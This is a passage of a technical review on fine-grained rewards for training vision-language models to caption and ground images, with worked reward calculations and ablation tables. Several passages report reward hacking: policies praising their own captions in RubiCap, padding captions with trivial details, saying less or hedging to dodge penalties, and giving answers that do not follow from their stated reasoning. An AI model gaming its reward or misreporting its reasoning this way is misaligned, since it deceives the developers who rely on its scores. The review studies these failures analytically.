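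A reported fall in hallucinations is therefore easier to trust than a report that omissions stayed the same. This is a problem for work on finer rewards, which needs the omission result to show that a policy hasn't simply learned to say less.

### What people add, and where they fail

People can notice errors that object-based tests don't cover, and RLAIF-V's improvement looked much smaller when people checked it. They can also judge whether an error matters to a reader, such as when a caption describes the background perfectly but gets the main subject wrong.

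Annotators find long captions hard to score consistently. Cheng and colleagues first asked annotators to rate descriptions from 1 to 5. Most captions covered the main content, so the annotators struggled to choose exact grades and often disagreed. The team switched to asking which of two captions was better. In a check of 400 pairs, annotators agreed with each other 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to different views of what deserves emphasis, which also make omissions hard to judge.

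Each comparison took 142 seconds on average, so the 6,522 comparisons required about 257 hours of work. Attention is likely to slip during such a task. The team used trained graduate students and monitored quality throughout. In ViGoR, Yan and colleagues avoided some of the difficulty by switching to simpler images, which makes their results less informative about complex scenes.

Many human evaluations are small because of their cost. Gunjal and colleagues used 50 images, and RLHF-V and RLAIF-V each used 146 answers. With 146 answers and a hallucination rate near 50%, the margin of error is about eight points either way. A sample of that size is large enough to detect RLAIF-V's drop of over 20 points, but too small to detect the two-point benefit of RLHF-V's weighted training.

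### Do people and machines rank models the same way?

In CapArena, Cheng and colleagues used people's choices between captions to rank 14 vision-language models, then tested whether automatic measures gave the same ranking. Annotators didn't know which model had written each caption. They were told to favour precise and informative captions, penalise hallucinations strictly, and choose the shorter caption if two were about equally good and one was noticeably too long.

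METEOR, an older measure of overlap with a reference caption, agreed reasonably well with people on individual pairs but ranked the models poorly. This can happen when a measure scores one model's style too highly in many pairs, which raises that model in the ranking. Mistakes spread evenly over all models would mostly cancel out.

Vision-language models did better as judges, especially when given a human caption for reference. Cheng and colleagues built an automatic version of the test, in which a judge compares each model's captions with those of three baseline models on 600 samples. Its scores correlated 94.3% with the human ranking, and a test costs about $4. POPE scores, by contrast, barely separated models that write good descriptions from those that don't.

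*RubiCap* (2026), a more recent paper on training captioning models, reports both judge-based comparisons, including CapArena's, and a study in which people choose between captions. Together these are stronger evidence than a model judge's rankings alone, such as GPT-4V's rankings of ViGoR's captions. *RubiCap* also warns that some of its other automatic scores correlate weakly with human judgement.

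The 94.3% figure is encouraging, but it comes from models that differ widely in size and quality. Two versions of one policy, before and after training, are usually much more alike. A judge that reliably ranks GPT-4o above a weak open model may not show whether a new reward made a policy slightly better, particularly if the same judge supplied the reward. To measure such small gains, people would need to compare the two versions directly, on many more than 146 answers.

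## Are models trained on finer rewards more accurate?

Comparing a trained policy with the model it started from shows whether training helped, but not whether the finer reward helped, because a whole-answer reward might have done just as well. To measure the finer reward's effect, researchers have to train the same starting model twice and change only how finely the reward model scores its answers.

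### What a fair comparison needs

The runs with finer and coarser rewards should start from the same policy and use the same images, prompts, judge and amount of training. The judge should also score the same thing in both. If it rates overall quality in one run and counts false claims in the other, the result mixes the effect of changing what is scored with the effect of scoring smaller units.

Comparisons should also account for compute, because a judge that lists every claim writes far more text than one that gives the whole answer a single score. With the same compute, the whole-answer judge could score each caption several times, and averaging four independent scores would halve their random error. The final test should count omissions as well as errors and use a different model from the one that gave the rewards.

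Most of the ablations described so far changed something besides the unit.

| Method | Result of the finer version | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Far fewer invented objects | The judge counted false claims instead of rating quality |
| FGAIF | Large gain on one test, little on two | Separate reward models for each type of error |
| Perceval | Small gains on most tests | An extra scorer for the reasoning, where plain GRPO scores only the final answer |
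| SCAPO | Better captions than GRPO | No comparison within a group of answers |

TLDR's ablation is cleaner because only the labels differ, but it tests the scorer and not a policy trained with it.

### ViGoR: one label per caption or one per sentence

Yan and colleagues made an early direct comparison in 2024. They retrained their reward model to give each caption a single label, used it to fine-tune LLaVA, and tested the result on MME, the set of short questions on ten skills.

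| Reward | MME total |
|---|---|
| None (original LLaVA) | 960.1 |
| One label per caption | 1,027.4 |
| One label per sentence | 1,309.3 |

The whole-caption reward gained 67 points, about a fifth of the 349 points that the per-sentence reward gained. But it was a weak baseline, because its training label was negative if any sentence in the caption was wrong. A caption with one mistake got the same label as a caption with five.

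If each sentence independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, a five-sentence caption passes (has no wrong sentences) 17% of the time, and all five of LLaVA's captions fail for 40% of images. With ten-sentence captions, all five fail for 87% of images. When all five fail, the labels can't be used to rank them. A graded score for the whole caption would have been a fairer comparison.

A second problem is that the detector may have contributed to the gain. The per-sentence score of 1,309.3 is also the score that Yan and colleagues report for the full ViGoR system, which includes the detector. If the whole-caption version ran without the detector, the source of the gain is unclear.

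An early version of the paper makes the detector a less likely explanation. It reports the same comparison on the team's own yes-or-no questions about objects, counts, colours and materials. LLaVA scored 378, the whole-caption model 403 and the per-sentence model 545. The per-sentence score matches that of the system trained on human labels without the detector. That system also deleted sentences about absent objects, but this step added only 15 and 23 points in two other comparisons, far less than the 142-point gap between the whole-caption and per-sentence models. The pass-or-fail label remains a problem in both versions of the paper.

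### How ClaimDiff-RL scores a caption

*ClaimDiff-RL* comes closer to a fair comparison, and it uses a much newer model. The team first fine-tuned its policy, Qwen3-VL-32B, on long captions written by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes eight captions for each of 10,000 images, and GRPO compares their rewards. Gemini also writes a reference caption for each image and acts as the judge.

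The judge first compares the policy's caption with the reference and lists the differences, which tells it where to look in the image. It then checks each difference against the image. Either caption can be right, and so can both or neither. For each side that is wrong, the judge names the error in its own words, such as "count mismatch", and gives it one of three levels of severity. By default, these have the following weights:

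- 1.6 for a false claim
- 1.25 for a missing or incomplete fact
- 1 for a problem of style or tone

Let E_A be the total weight of the policy's errors and E_B the total weight of the reference's errors. D is the number of differences and W is the largest weight. The paper tests two rewards:

R_relative = ½ − ½ · (E_A − E_B) / (W · D)

R_actor = 1 − E_A / (W · D)

The relative reward is above ½ when the errors in the policy's caption are less serious in total than those in the reference. The actor-only reward counts only the policy's errors ("actor" is the paper's word for the policy).

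Suppose the reference reads, "A woman sits at a table under a green awning, next to four empty chairs. A long queue waits at the door." The policy generates, "A woman sits at a table under a red awning, next to three empty chairs." The image shows a green awning, three chairs and a queue.

| Difference | Who is right | Policy's error | Reference's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green awning | Reference | False claim, 1.6 | None |
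| Three or four chairs | Policy | None | False claim, 1.6 |
| Queue missing or present | Reference | Missing fact, 1.25 | None |

E_A is 2.85, E_B is 1.6, and W · D is 1.6 × 3 = 4.8, so the relative reward is 0.37 and the actor-only reward is 0.41. The next table shows how three changes to the policy's caption would affect both rewards.

| Policy's caption | D | E_A | E_B | Relative | Actor-only |
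|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3 | 2.85 | 1.6 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Leaves out the awning's colour | 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Calls the awning green | 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Adds the waiter | 4 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Leaving out a doubtful colour helps a little, but getting it right helps much more. Mentioning the waiter, who is in the image but not in the reference, also raises both rewards, assuming the judge counts him as an omission from the reference. Under the actor-only reward, this helps only by making the existing errors a smaller share of the caption. A caption with no errors already earns 1, so further detail adds nothing. The relative reward can keep rising because each true detail missing from the reference counts against the reference, which probably explains why this reward leads to fuller captions.

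### Closing two loopholes

If the judge finds no differences, D is zero and the formulas are undefined. The method then gives the caption a fixed neutral reward rather than 1, because a short, vague caption may give the judge nothing to compare. As a result, a flawless caption that agrees with a flawless reference also gets only the neutral reward.

A policy could also avoid errors by hedging, for example by writing "possibly red or green". The judge's instructions treat this as an error when the image is clear. In addition, a program counts phrases such as "might be" and "appears", allows one for every 90 words, and multiplies the reward by

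exp(−0.1 · number of phrases over the limit).

A 250-word caption is allowed two such phrases. If it contains five, its reward is multiplied by 0.74, so a reward of 0.60 falls to 0.44. The list also includes "around", so a caption could lose reward for saying that people are standing around a table.

The penalty reduced hedging, as intended. With the relative reward, hedging phrases fell from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words, or from about four to two in a 250-word caption. Hallucinations and omissions barely changed.

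### Four rewards for one policy

The team trained four policies from the same fine-tuned model, with the same images, training settings and judge. Two used the claim-based rewards. For the other two, Gemini scored the whole caption from 0 to 10, with access to the reference caption for one policy and without it for the other.

Both whole-answer rewards reduced hallucinations but increased omissions, especially without the reference. With the actor-only reward, hallucinations fell more slowly and omissions rose little. Captions stayed longest with the relative reward, which also kept omissions low. The paper plots these trends but gives no table of values for the whole-answer runs.

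It does give scores for CAPability, the captioning test that combines correctness and coverage. The last column is the average score on five benchmarks of general questions about images, which none of the rewards targeted.

| Reward | Object counts, F1 | Spatial relations, F1 | Written text, F1 | CAPability average, F1 | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 44.1 | 57.9 | 95.4 | 69.5 | 58.2 |
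| Whole answer, no reference | 31.1 | 55.6 | 91.5 | 65.8 | 60.1 |
| Whole answer, with reference | 37.0 | 57.2 | 93.8 | 67.9 | 61.3 |
| Claims, actor-only | 45.6 | 59.0 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 60.7 |
| Claims, relative | 49.8 | 64.2 | 95.4 | 71.5 | 63.5 |

On CAPability, models trained with either claim-based reward scored higher than those trained with either whole-answer reward, but only the one trained with the relative claim-based reward improved on the starting model. About two thirds of its gain came from object counts and spatial relations. It outscored Gemini, which had written its references and judged its captions, on object counts (49.8 to 48.5) and spatial relations (64.2 to 62.8). The actor-only policy scored 0.2 points below the starting model, which is effectively no change.

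The whole-answer policy with a reference scored 2.1 points higher than the one without. Replacing the single score with a list of the policy's errors added another 1.4, and counting the reference's errors as well added 2.2. The 1.4-point gain, the smallest of the three, comes closest to isolating the effect of granularity.

The experiment does not include a whole-answer version of the relative reward, such as one that measures how much better the caption is than the reference overall. It is therefore unclear how much of the 2.2 points depends on splitting captions into claims.

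Results on general questions are less favourable to finer rewards. The model trained with the whole-answer reward with a reference scored 61.3, and the one trained with the actor-only claim reward scored 60.7, although according to the paper's text, whole-answer rewards recovered less. The relative reward again did best. Qwen3-VL scored 66.9 before any caption training and 58.2 after fine-tuning on captions, and none of the four rewards recovered the full loss.

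When the team skipped this fine-tuning and applied the actor-only reward directly to the original model, the model's score rose slightly, to 67.5. The paper doesn't report a result for a whole-answer reward from the same starting point, so the gain may not depend on the claims.

### Was the whole-answer reward a fair opponent?

The comparison is better controlled than most because the starting model, images and judge were the same, but the instructions differed slightly. Both whole-answer prompts instructed Gemini to "penalize hallucination more than omission" but didn't specify by how much, while the claim-based rewards set the ratio at 1.6 to 1.25. If Gemini used a much larger ratio, the whole-answer policies said less partly because of that instruction.

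The amount of training may also have favoured the claim-based rewards. The team compared all policies after 200 steps, because performance got worse after that. The whole-answer policies reached high rewards early and shortened their captions sharply, so they might have done better at an earlier step, before they had left out so much. The fairest comparison would use the best step for each reward, chosen on separate images.

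Another concern is that Gemini wrote the captions for fine-tuning and the references for reinforcement learning, gave the rewards, and scored the diagnostic test of hallucinations and omissions. All four policies learned from Gemini's scores, so a general bias in its scoring would not necessarily favour either kind of reward. But the diagnostic test uses almost the same procedure as the claim-based rewards. In both, Gemini looks for differences from a reference caption and checks them against the image, so policies trained with these rewards were in effect trained for the test.

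The CAPability results are stronger evidence because people checked the correct answers, and the benchmark's standard judge is GPT-4 Turbo. Repeating the judging changes precision and recall by about one point, so variation in the judging alone is unlikely to explain the relative reward's 3.6-point lead over the better whole-answer reward. But the paper reports only one training run for each reward, and a second run could give somewhat different scores.

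The comparison also did not give the two judges equal compute. The whole-answer judge outputs a number and one short sentence, while the claim judge outputs several lines for every difference in each of the eight captions. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges the extra compute and suggests training a smaller judge or using claim-by-claim scoring only for uncertain cases. It does not test whether averaging several whole-answer scores, with the same total compute, would narrow the gap.

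### Choosing between hallucinations and omissions

Because the claim judge records false claims and missing facts separately, the team could change their relative weight and train again. The table gives per-image averages on the diagnostic test for the relative reward, before the team added the hedging penalty. The second column gives λ from the two-caption example, which is how heavily the reward penalises a false claim compared with a missing fact.

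| Weights for style, missing fact, false claim | λ | Hallucinations | Omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 2.67 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 (default) | 1.28 | 1.60 | 0.76 | 2.36 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 2.24 |

Moving from equal weights to the default removed 0.58 hallucinations per image and added 0.27 omissions. Moving from the default to the heaviest weights removed another 0.28 hallucinations and added another 0.16 omissions. If a hallucination is at least as bad as an omission, the heaviest weights give the best result of the three. The default is better than the heaviest weights only if a hallucination is less than about 0.57 times as bad as an omission.

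The team still chose the middle setting, partly because of a separate check on 3,000 images. In that check, captions from the middle setting had on average 0.52 more errors than Gemini's, compared with 0.92 more for equal weights and 0.86 more for the heaviest weighting. These counts include style errors.

The weights give less exact control than the table suggests. Between the second and third rows, λ hardly changes, yet hallucinations fall by 18%. The weight of style errors changes more, dropping from 63% to 50% of the weight of a false claim, but it is not obvious why this would reduce hallucinations. With 160 test images and one training run per setting, some of the fall could be chance. The omission counts are also less reliable than the hallucination counts, since judges agree less about what is missing.

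Even so, the curve supports a practical advantage of claim-based rewards. A developer can set the balance with numbers and measure the effect. A developer can also request a different balance in a whole-answer prompt, but the judge then decides how to apply that request to each caption.

### Checklists against a score from 0 to 10

*RubiCap* also compares detailed scoring with whole-caption scores, but it splits the judgement into criteria written for each image. Five vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first describe the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro then treats a detail as correct if at least three of the five mention it, and looks for important details that the policy missed or got wrong. It turns each missed or wrong detail into a yes-or-no criterion weighted 1, 2 or 3.

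For the café, the criteria might be "says that the awning is green" (weight 2), "mentions the queue at the door" (weight 2) and "does not mention a dog" (weight 3). A caption that mentions the queue and doesn't mention a dog, but calls the awning red, earns 5 of the 7 points, or 0.71. GRPO then uses this score as the reward for the whole caption.

The team compared the criteria-based reward with two rewards in which a judge scored the whole caption from 0 to 10, one with a reference and one without. They tested the trained models on CapArena, using GPT-4.1 to choose between captions. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, training on the criteria raised the win rate against the untrained model by 20.8 points on one set of images and by 14.4 on another. The criteria-based reward beat both whole-caption rewards at every model size.

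One of those rewards failed badly. With the reference available, the 2- and 3-billion-parameter policies learned to praise their own captions instead of describing the image. On the first set of images, the 3-billion-parameter policy won only 7.8% of comparisons with the model it started from. *RubiCap* concludes that vague judgements of overall quality allow such shortcuts.

That is a real risk, but the experiment changes much more than granularity. The whole-caption judge was a single 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL. The criteria drew on five models, several of them much stronger, and a text-only model only had to check whether the caption met them. The finer reward therefore gave the policy better information about the image as well as more detailed scores. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, where Gemini 3 Pro gave the whole-answer scores, access to a reference improved the results. The collapse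 may therefore be due more to a weak judge than to the use of a single score.

### Precision and recall in video captions

Researchers have also applied claim-based rewards to video. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CuRe, which rewards correctness and coverage separately. A language model splits the policy's caption into claims and sorts them into categories. A vision-language model then checks each claim against the video and matches the true ones to claims in a Gemini caption.

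For each category, let n be the number of claims the policy makes and N the number in the reference. Of the policy's claims, m are true and match the reference, and u are true but absent from it. The scores are

precision = (m + 0.5u) / n

recall = (m + 0.5k) / (N + 0.5k), where k is the smaller of u and N − m.

A true claim that is not in the reference earns half credit. The limit k stops the policy from raising recall by adding endless minor details. Precision and recall are averaged over categories, and the reward is 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall, minus a penalty for excessive length.

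Suppose the reference has four claims in one category. The policy makes ten, of which two match the reference, seven are other true details and one is false. Precision is 0.55 and recall 0.60, so the reward is 0.57 before any length penalty. If the policy adds 20 more true but trivial details, precision falls to 0.52, recall stays the same and the reward drops to 0.54. Without the limit, the same additions would raise recall from 0.73 to 0.89 and the reward from 0.61 to 0.63. In Gao and colleagues' training runs, policies without the limit padded their captions with correct but redundant detail.

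They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B on Gemini captions and then trained it with CuRe on 8,000 videos. These are the model's scores on two video captioning tests.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM-1K, precision | 33.4 | 48.2 |
| DREAM-1K, recall | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| DREAM-1K, F1 | 35.7 | 41.4 |
| VCapsBench, accuracy | 61.3 | 67.8 |
| VCapsBench, coverage | 71.5 | 78.6 |

On DREAM-1K, precision rose by 15 points while recall fell by two. The reward gives precision more than twice the weight of recall, so some loss of recall is unsurprising. On VCapsBench, which uses questions to test what a caption contains, coverage rose by seven points. The policy may be mentioning more details overall but fewer of the ones that count toward recall on DREAM-1K.

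The captions also made useful training data. When the team used the trained policy to rewrite the captions in three video datasets, models trained on the new captions generally did better on questions about videos. On VideoMME, the gains were about two points for each dataset. Some scores fell, including the MMVU score for one dataset, which dropped from 38.1 to 37.4.

All these scores reflect both the reward and the fine-tuning on Gemini captions. They are good evidence that a claim-based reward can be part of a successful training recipe, but they don't show whether it works better than a whole-answer reward from the same judge.

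### Ties, losses and the case for one score

Finer rewards do not always give better results. Whole-answer methods matched or beat FiSAO's token-level rewards at reducing the share of faulty captions, and Perceval did worse than plain GRPO on three of four tests when its penalty was too strong. These cases and the actor-only results above suggest that a fine-grained reward can lose its advantage because it is poorly calibrated or because of how it combines its scores.

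Some researchers prefer a coarse reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which concerns text-only models, gives an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction with documents retrieved for the question, and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that this is simpler than designing a continuous score and gives a less noisy signal. A policy also can't make up for a false claim by adding safe ones, as it could if the reward were an average of scores across claims.

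This rule suits questions where "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, because declining to guess still gets a reward of 1. It works much less well for image descriptions, because longer captions are more likely to contain an error and a policy can increase its reward by writing less. If each caption made 40 claims, and each claim had an independent 5% chance of being false, all eight captions in a GRPO group would fail about a third of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from those images. For a one-claim answer, such as the number of chairs, the all-or-nothing reward and the claim-based reward are the same.

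## Do finer rewards make answers easier to interpret and check?

A fine-grained reward could make a model easier to interpret in three different ways, and evidence for one says little about the others.

| Property | In the café | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reward | The scorer marks "red" as a wrong colour | People find or fix errors better with the marks |
| Visible evidence | The answer comes with a box around the awning, or a line copied from the menu | The boxes and quotations are correct |
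| Evidence in use | The model answers "green" because of what is in the box | The answer changes when the evidence changes |

A model can mark the relevant evidence in an image without using it to answer. For example, it may answer "green" based on the street scene as a whole and still draw an accurate box around the awning.

### Rewards that people can read

ClaimDiff-RL's judge lists each error in a caption with its type and severity, so a developer can see what to fix, which isn't possible from a single score such as 0.37. TLDR marks which tokens are wrong, and in a small trial by Fu and colleagues, these marks helped people correct captions about three times as fast.

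The speed-up is direct evidence that the rewards are readable, because people did the task. But it measures only time, and faster correction can leave more errors behind. As an invented example, suppose a person working alone finds 60% of the errors in a caption, and the scorer marks 40% of them. If the person checks only the marked words, they fix at most 40% of the errors, fewer than they would find alone. If they also read the rest as carefully as they would have without marks, they find 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%, but save less time.

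TLDR may miss errors, since it marked errors in only 3% of GPT-4V's captions. A trial of these marks should therefore measure both the time taken and the errors left in the final text.

*onPanda* (2026) describes a tool for correcting a model's answer token by token, which can also display error probabilities and alternative words at critical positions. The accompanying dataset has 7,491 annotation sessions, mostly in Chinese and involving images. For the 652 sessions in the test set, the benchmark uses the position of the annotator's first correction and the replacement text. Researchers can use these records to check whether a scorer marks the same word that a person would fix.

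A readable reward mainly helps developers. Training converts its marks into numbers, and users see no marks on the trained model's captions unless the developer also runs the scorer on them. The answer itself therefore has to include the evidence users need to check it.

### Rewarding the right box

The most common visible evidence is a box, and IoU gives it a score. Suppose image coordinates run from 0 to 1,000, and the awning's correct box extends from 200 to 800 across and from 100 to 300 down. Its area is 600 × 200 = 120,000. The policy draws a box of the same size, but 100 units too far to the right. The two boxes share 500 × 200 = 100,000 and together cover 120,000 + 120,000 − 100,000 = 140,000, so

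IoU = 100,000 / 140,000 = 0.71.

The same shift would give an IoU of 0 for a bell 100 units wide, so an IoU reward requires much more precision for small objects.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, used IoU as a GRPO reward for Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model. For object detection, the reward is

R = R_IoU + R_conf + R_format.

R_IoU is the average IoU of the policy's boxes, and R_format checks that the output has the required layout. The policy also states a confidence c for each box. A box scores c if it matches a real object and 1 − c if it doesn't, and R_conf is the average of these scores.

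Suppose the policy boxes the awning with an IoU of 0.71 and a confidence of 0.9, and also boxes the non-existent dog with a confidence of 0.6. R_IoU is (0.71 + 0)/2 = 0.36 and R_conf is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. Adding 1 for the format gives a total of 2.01.

Stated confidence could help a reader decide which boxes to check, but this reward doesn't train honest probabilities. If a box has a probability p of matching, the expected confidence reward is

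pc + (1 − p)(1 − c) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)c.

When p is above 0.5, this is highest at c = 1, so a policy with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 100% confidence. With a score based on squared error, it would do best by stating 60%.

The table compares Visual-RFT with supervised fine-tuning for the 2-billion-parameter model. The detection scores are mean average precision, which falls when a model misses objects or draws false boxes.

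| Test | Original | Supervised | Visual-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO detection, four training images per category | 19.6 | 25.2 | 40.6 |
| COCO detection, categories absent from training | 9.6 | 16.7 | 27.9 |
| LISA, average IoU | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |

The questions in LISA describe objects indirectly, for example as what someone in a room would sit on to write. Training used only 239 of its images. The gain was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose average IoU rose from 40.4 to 43.9.

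These results show that an IoU reward can teach a model to draw better boxes from little data. The experiments don't compare finer with coarser rewards, and here the box is the answer itself. The model writes reasoning before the box, but the reward doesn't check whether that reasoning is true. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to a deeper understanding of the task, but scores for boxes can't establish that.

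### Finding every object

Some answers need several boxes. A reader can check a count of three chairs only if all three have one. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GeM-VG*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL to find any number of objects across several images, with the reward

R = R_format + R_image + R_precision + R_recall.

The image reward measures whether the policy picked the right images, regardless of where it puts the boxes. The precision reward is the average IoU of the matched boxes. The recall reward is the share of the correct objects that have a matching box with an IoU of at least 0.5. If the policy finds two of the café's three chairs, with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6, its precision reward is 0.70 and its recall reward is 0.67.

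Zheng and colleagues tested the two box-level rewards separately on four sets of images. The table shows detection scores.

| Box-level rewards | Aerial drone | Aquarium | Hands | Thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.3 | 23.7 | 48.7 | 40.5 |
| Recall only | 3.3 | 19.1 | 49.3 | 41.1 |
| Precision only | 2.1 | 17.3 | 25.2 | 49.3 |
| Both | 5.3 | 25.6 | 56.6 | 45.4 |

The score for hands fell by almost half when precision was the only reward. Zheng and colleagues say this happened because the policy had no incentive to find every object. Using both rewards beat the baseline on all four sets, although precision alone did better on thermal images. They treat the image reward as coarse feedback and did not ablate it here, so the comparison doesn't show how much choosing the right image contributes.

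Their training also shows that rewarding correct boxes can lead a policy to stop writing out its reasoning. The policy could either reason in writing before drawing its boxes or draw them directly. After supervised training, written reasoning helped on questions that need inference (62.9% correct, against 45.4% for direct answers) but hurt when the task was to locate a region (80.6% against 86.0%). Without further intervention, reinforcement learning soon led the policy to answer directly almost every time.

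Zheng and colleagues therefore adjusted the reward early in training by adding a bonus for whichever way of answering had become less common. Later, they gave failed answers with written reasoning a small bonus for length, capped so that no failed answer could outscore a successful one. Average accuracy on a multi-image test was 74.3% with these adjustments and 71.9% without them. Developers who want users to see the reasoning may need to reward more than correct locations.

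### Boxes inside the reasoning

In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3, to put coordinates next to the objects it mentions as it reasons. For the café, it might write "the waiter [box] stands in front of the woman [box]".

The training data started as correct reasoning collected from larger models. A language model listed the objects that the reasoning relied on, and an automated agent located each one with SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images. The resulting dataset has 19,909 pieces of reasoning with 107,613 object tags. One version marks the objects with boxes and another marks them with points.

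During reinforcement learning, a small vision-language model matches each object on the reference list with a tag in the policy's reasoning. The grounding reward is the average IoU over the listed objects, and an object without a matching tag counts as 0. If the list contains the woman, the waiter and the table, and the policy boxes the first two with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.7, the reward is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0)/3 = 0.50. Boxing the awning, which isn't on the list, would not change the reward. The team didn't want to penalise additional evidence, since the list may omit useful objects.

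The total reward is

R = N(R_base) + 0.5 · N(R_ground),

where N normalises each reward across the current batch. R_base is mostly the reward for a correct answer, plus small rewards for format and a penalty for unfinished output.

The base and grounding rewards need separate normalisation because their scales differ. Suppose N subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the base reward and 0.05 for the grounding reward. A right answer then scores 1/0.5 = 2 more than a wrong one. With a grounding weight of 0.5, raising the average IoU by 0.1 adds 0.5 × 0.1/0.05 = 1. Without normalisation, a right answer would still add 1, but the same rise in IoU would add only 0.05.

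For points, the reward is an F1 score. Each point counts as correct if it lies inside an object that no other point has already matched. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs of each test.

| Test | Boxes, no grounding reward | Boxes, with reward | Points, no grounding reward | Points, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 37.24 | 38.81 | 39.03 | 39.31 |
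| CountQA (counting) | 10.73 | 11.19 | 12.34 | 11.65 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 66.82 | 68.08 | 65.38 | 64.67 |
| EmbSpatial (spatial relations) | 57.62 | 59.93 | 60.25 | 60.88 |
| SpatialMQA (spatial relations) | 37.64 | 38.68 | 39.13 | 39.01 |
| MultihopSpatial (several steps) | 34.89 | 37.68 | 37.03 | 37.01 |

The box reward improved all six scores, by 1.6 points on average. The point reward made almost no difference overall. Zhang and colleagues suspect it gives weaker guidance, because a point gets the same reward anywhere inside the object, while IoU rises gradually as a box improves.

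They also report a much larger advantage over a policy that reasoned only in text, but that policy failed in training. Its answers kept getting shorter, and its final score on EmbSpatial was 20.5%, compared with 49.1% for the original Gemma. The comparisons with and without the grounding reward are more informative.

Correct boxes can still omit objects a reader needs to check the answer. In one of their examples, the question is which blue object is closest to a brown chair, and the choices are a cup, a table and two bowls. The policy boxes a blue mug and the chair, then concludes that the mug is closest. It doesn't box the table or the bowls, so the reader has to search for them to check the comparison.

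### Writing down the evidence first

A model can also show its evidence as text, especially when the image is a document page. In *VisRAG2.0*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model, EVisRAG, to answer questions from several retrieved pages. It first describes the pages, then records the relevant evidence from each one or notes that there is none, and then reasons and answers. When asked to name the only chemist in a list, it records that one page gives Richard W. Mann's title as "Chief Chemist". A user can check that line without reading every page.

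During training, a perception reward applies to the stage that produces descriptions and recorded evidence, an answer reward applies to the stage that produces the reasoning and final answer, and a format reward applies to both. Each token's reward is the average of the rewards for its stage, and GRPO's group comparison then turns this average into an advantage.

Suppose two outputs have the right format, but one records the right evidence and gives the wrong answer, while the other does the reverse. Each reward is 1 or 0.

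| Output | Evidence tokens | Answer tokens | All tokens, if every reward applies everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right evidence, wrong answer | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67 |
| Wrong evidence, right answer | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 |

Suppose one output has good evidence but a bad answer, and another has bad evidence but a good answer. If every reward applies to every token, the two outputs get the same total reward and the model learns nothing from them. If the evidence and answer rewards each apply only to their own tokens, training can reinforce the good evidence from the first output and the good answer from the second.

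Sun and colleagues tested these choices with five random seeds, more than most of the experiments described so far used. The figures are average accuracy over five sets of questions about charts, documents and slides.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning, answer-based reward | 67.1% ± 1.6 |
| Evidence first, answer-based reward | 69.9% ± 1.9 |
| Evidence first, perception reward added, applied to all tokens | 70.9% ± 2.0 |
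| Evidence first, each reward applied to its own stage | 74.9% ± 0.8 |

Keeping each reward to its own stage added four points, more than either recording evidence or adding the perception reward. This is good support for applying rewards locally, but less direct support for the accuracy of the recorded evidence, because the table gives scores only for the answers. The perception reward also compares the evidence with a record written by a larger model, and people checked only 100 of the training examples.

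### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, scored the reasoning as well as the answer. They used questions about space, such as which object is closer or where something would be from another viewpoint. Their method, FGRPO, makes three checks:

- **Do the sentences match the image?** A program removes sentences without visual content, such as plans for what to do next. A judge sees the image, the question and the reasoning so far, and marks each remaining sentence as correct, incorrect or making no visual claim. The score is the share of visual sentences that are correct.
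- **Are the boxes in the right places?** A program pairs the policy's boxes with the correct ones and adds up their overlap scores. It then divides by the number of boxes in the larger set, so both missing and extra boxes lower the score. The overlap measure is a version of IoU that also considers the distance between centres and the boxes' proportions.
- **Does the reasoning support the answer?** A judge reads the text without the image and gives 1 if the answer follows from the reasoning and 0 otherwise.

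Suppose there are two correct boxes and the policy draws three, two of which match with overlap scores of 0.7 and 0.6. The box score is (0.7 + 0.6)/3 = 0.43. The third check does not test whether the reasoning is true. For example, "The awning is red, so the answer is red" passes even if the awning is green.

The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with rewards only for the right answer and format. It reached 65.2% accuracy over seven tests, but the judge found more than a quarter of what it said about the images wrong, giving it an average score of 72.7% for visual sentences. For 26.1% of questions, the reasoning didn't support the answer. In one case, the model's reasoning led to "lamp", but it gave the correct answer, "box".

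Rewarding only the answer widened this mismatch during training. Over 1,000 steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of answers that didn't follow from the written reasoning rose from 7.4% to 26.1%.

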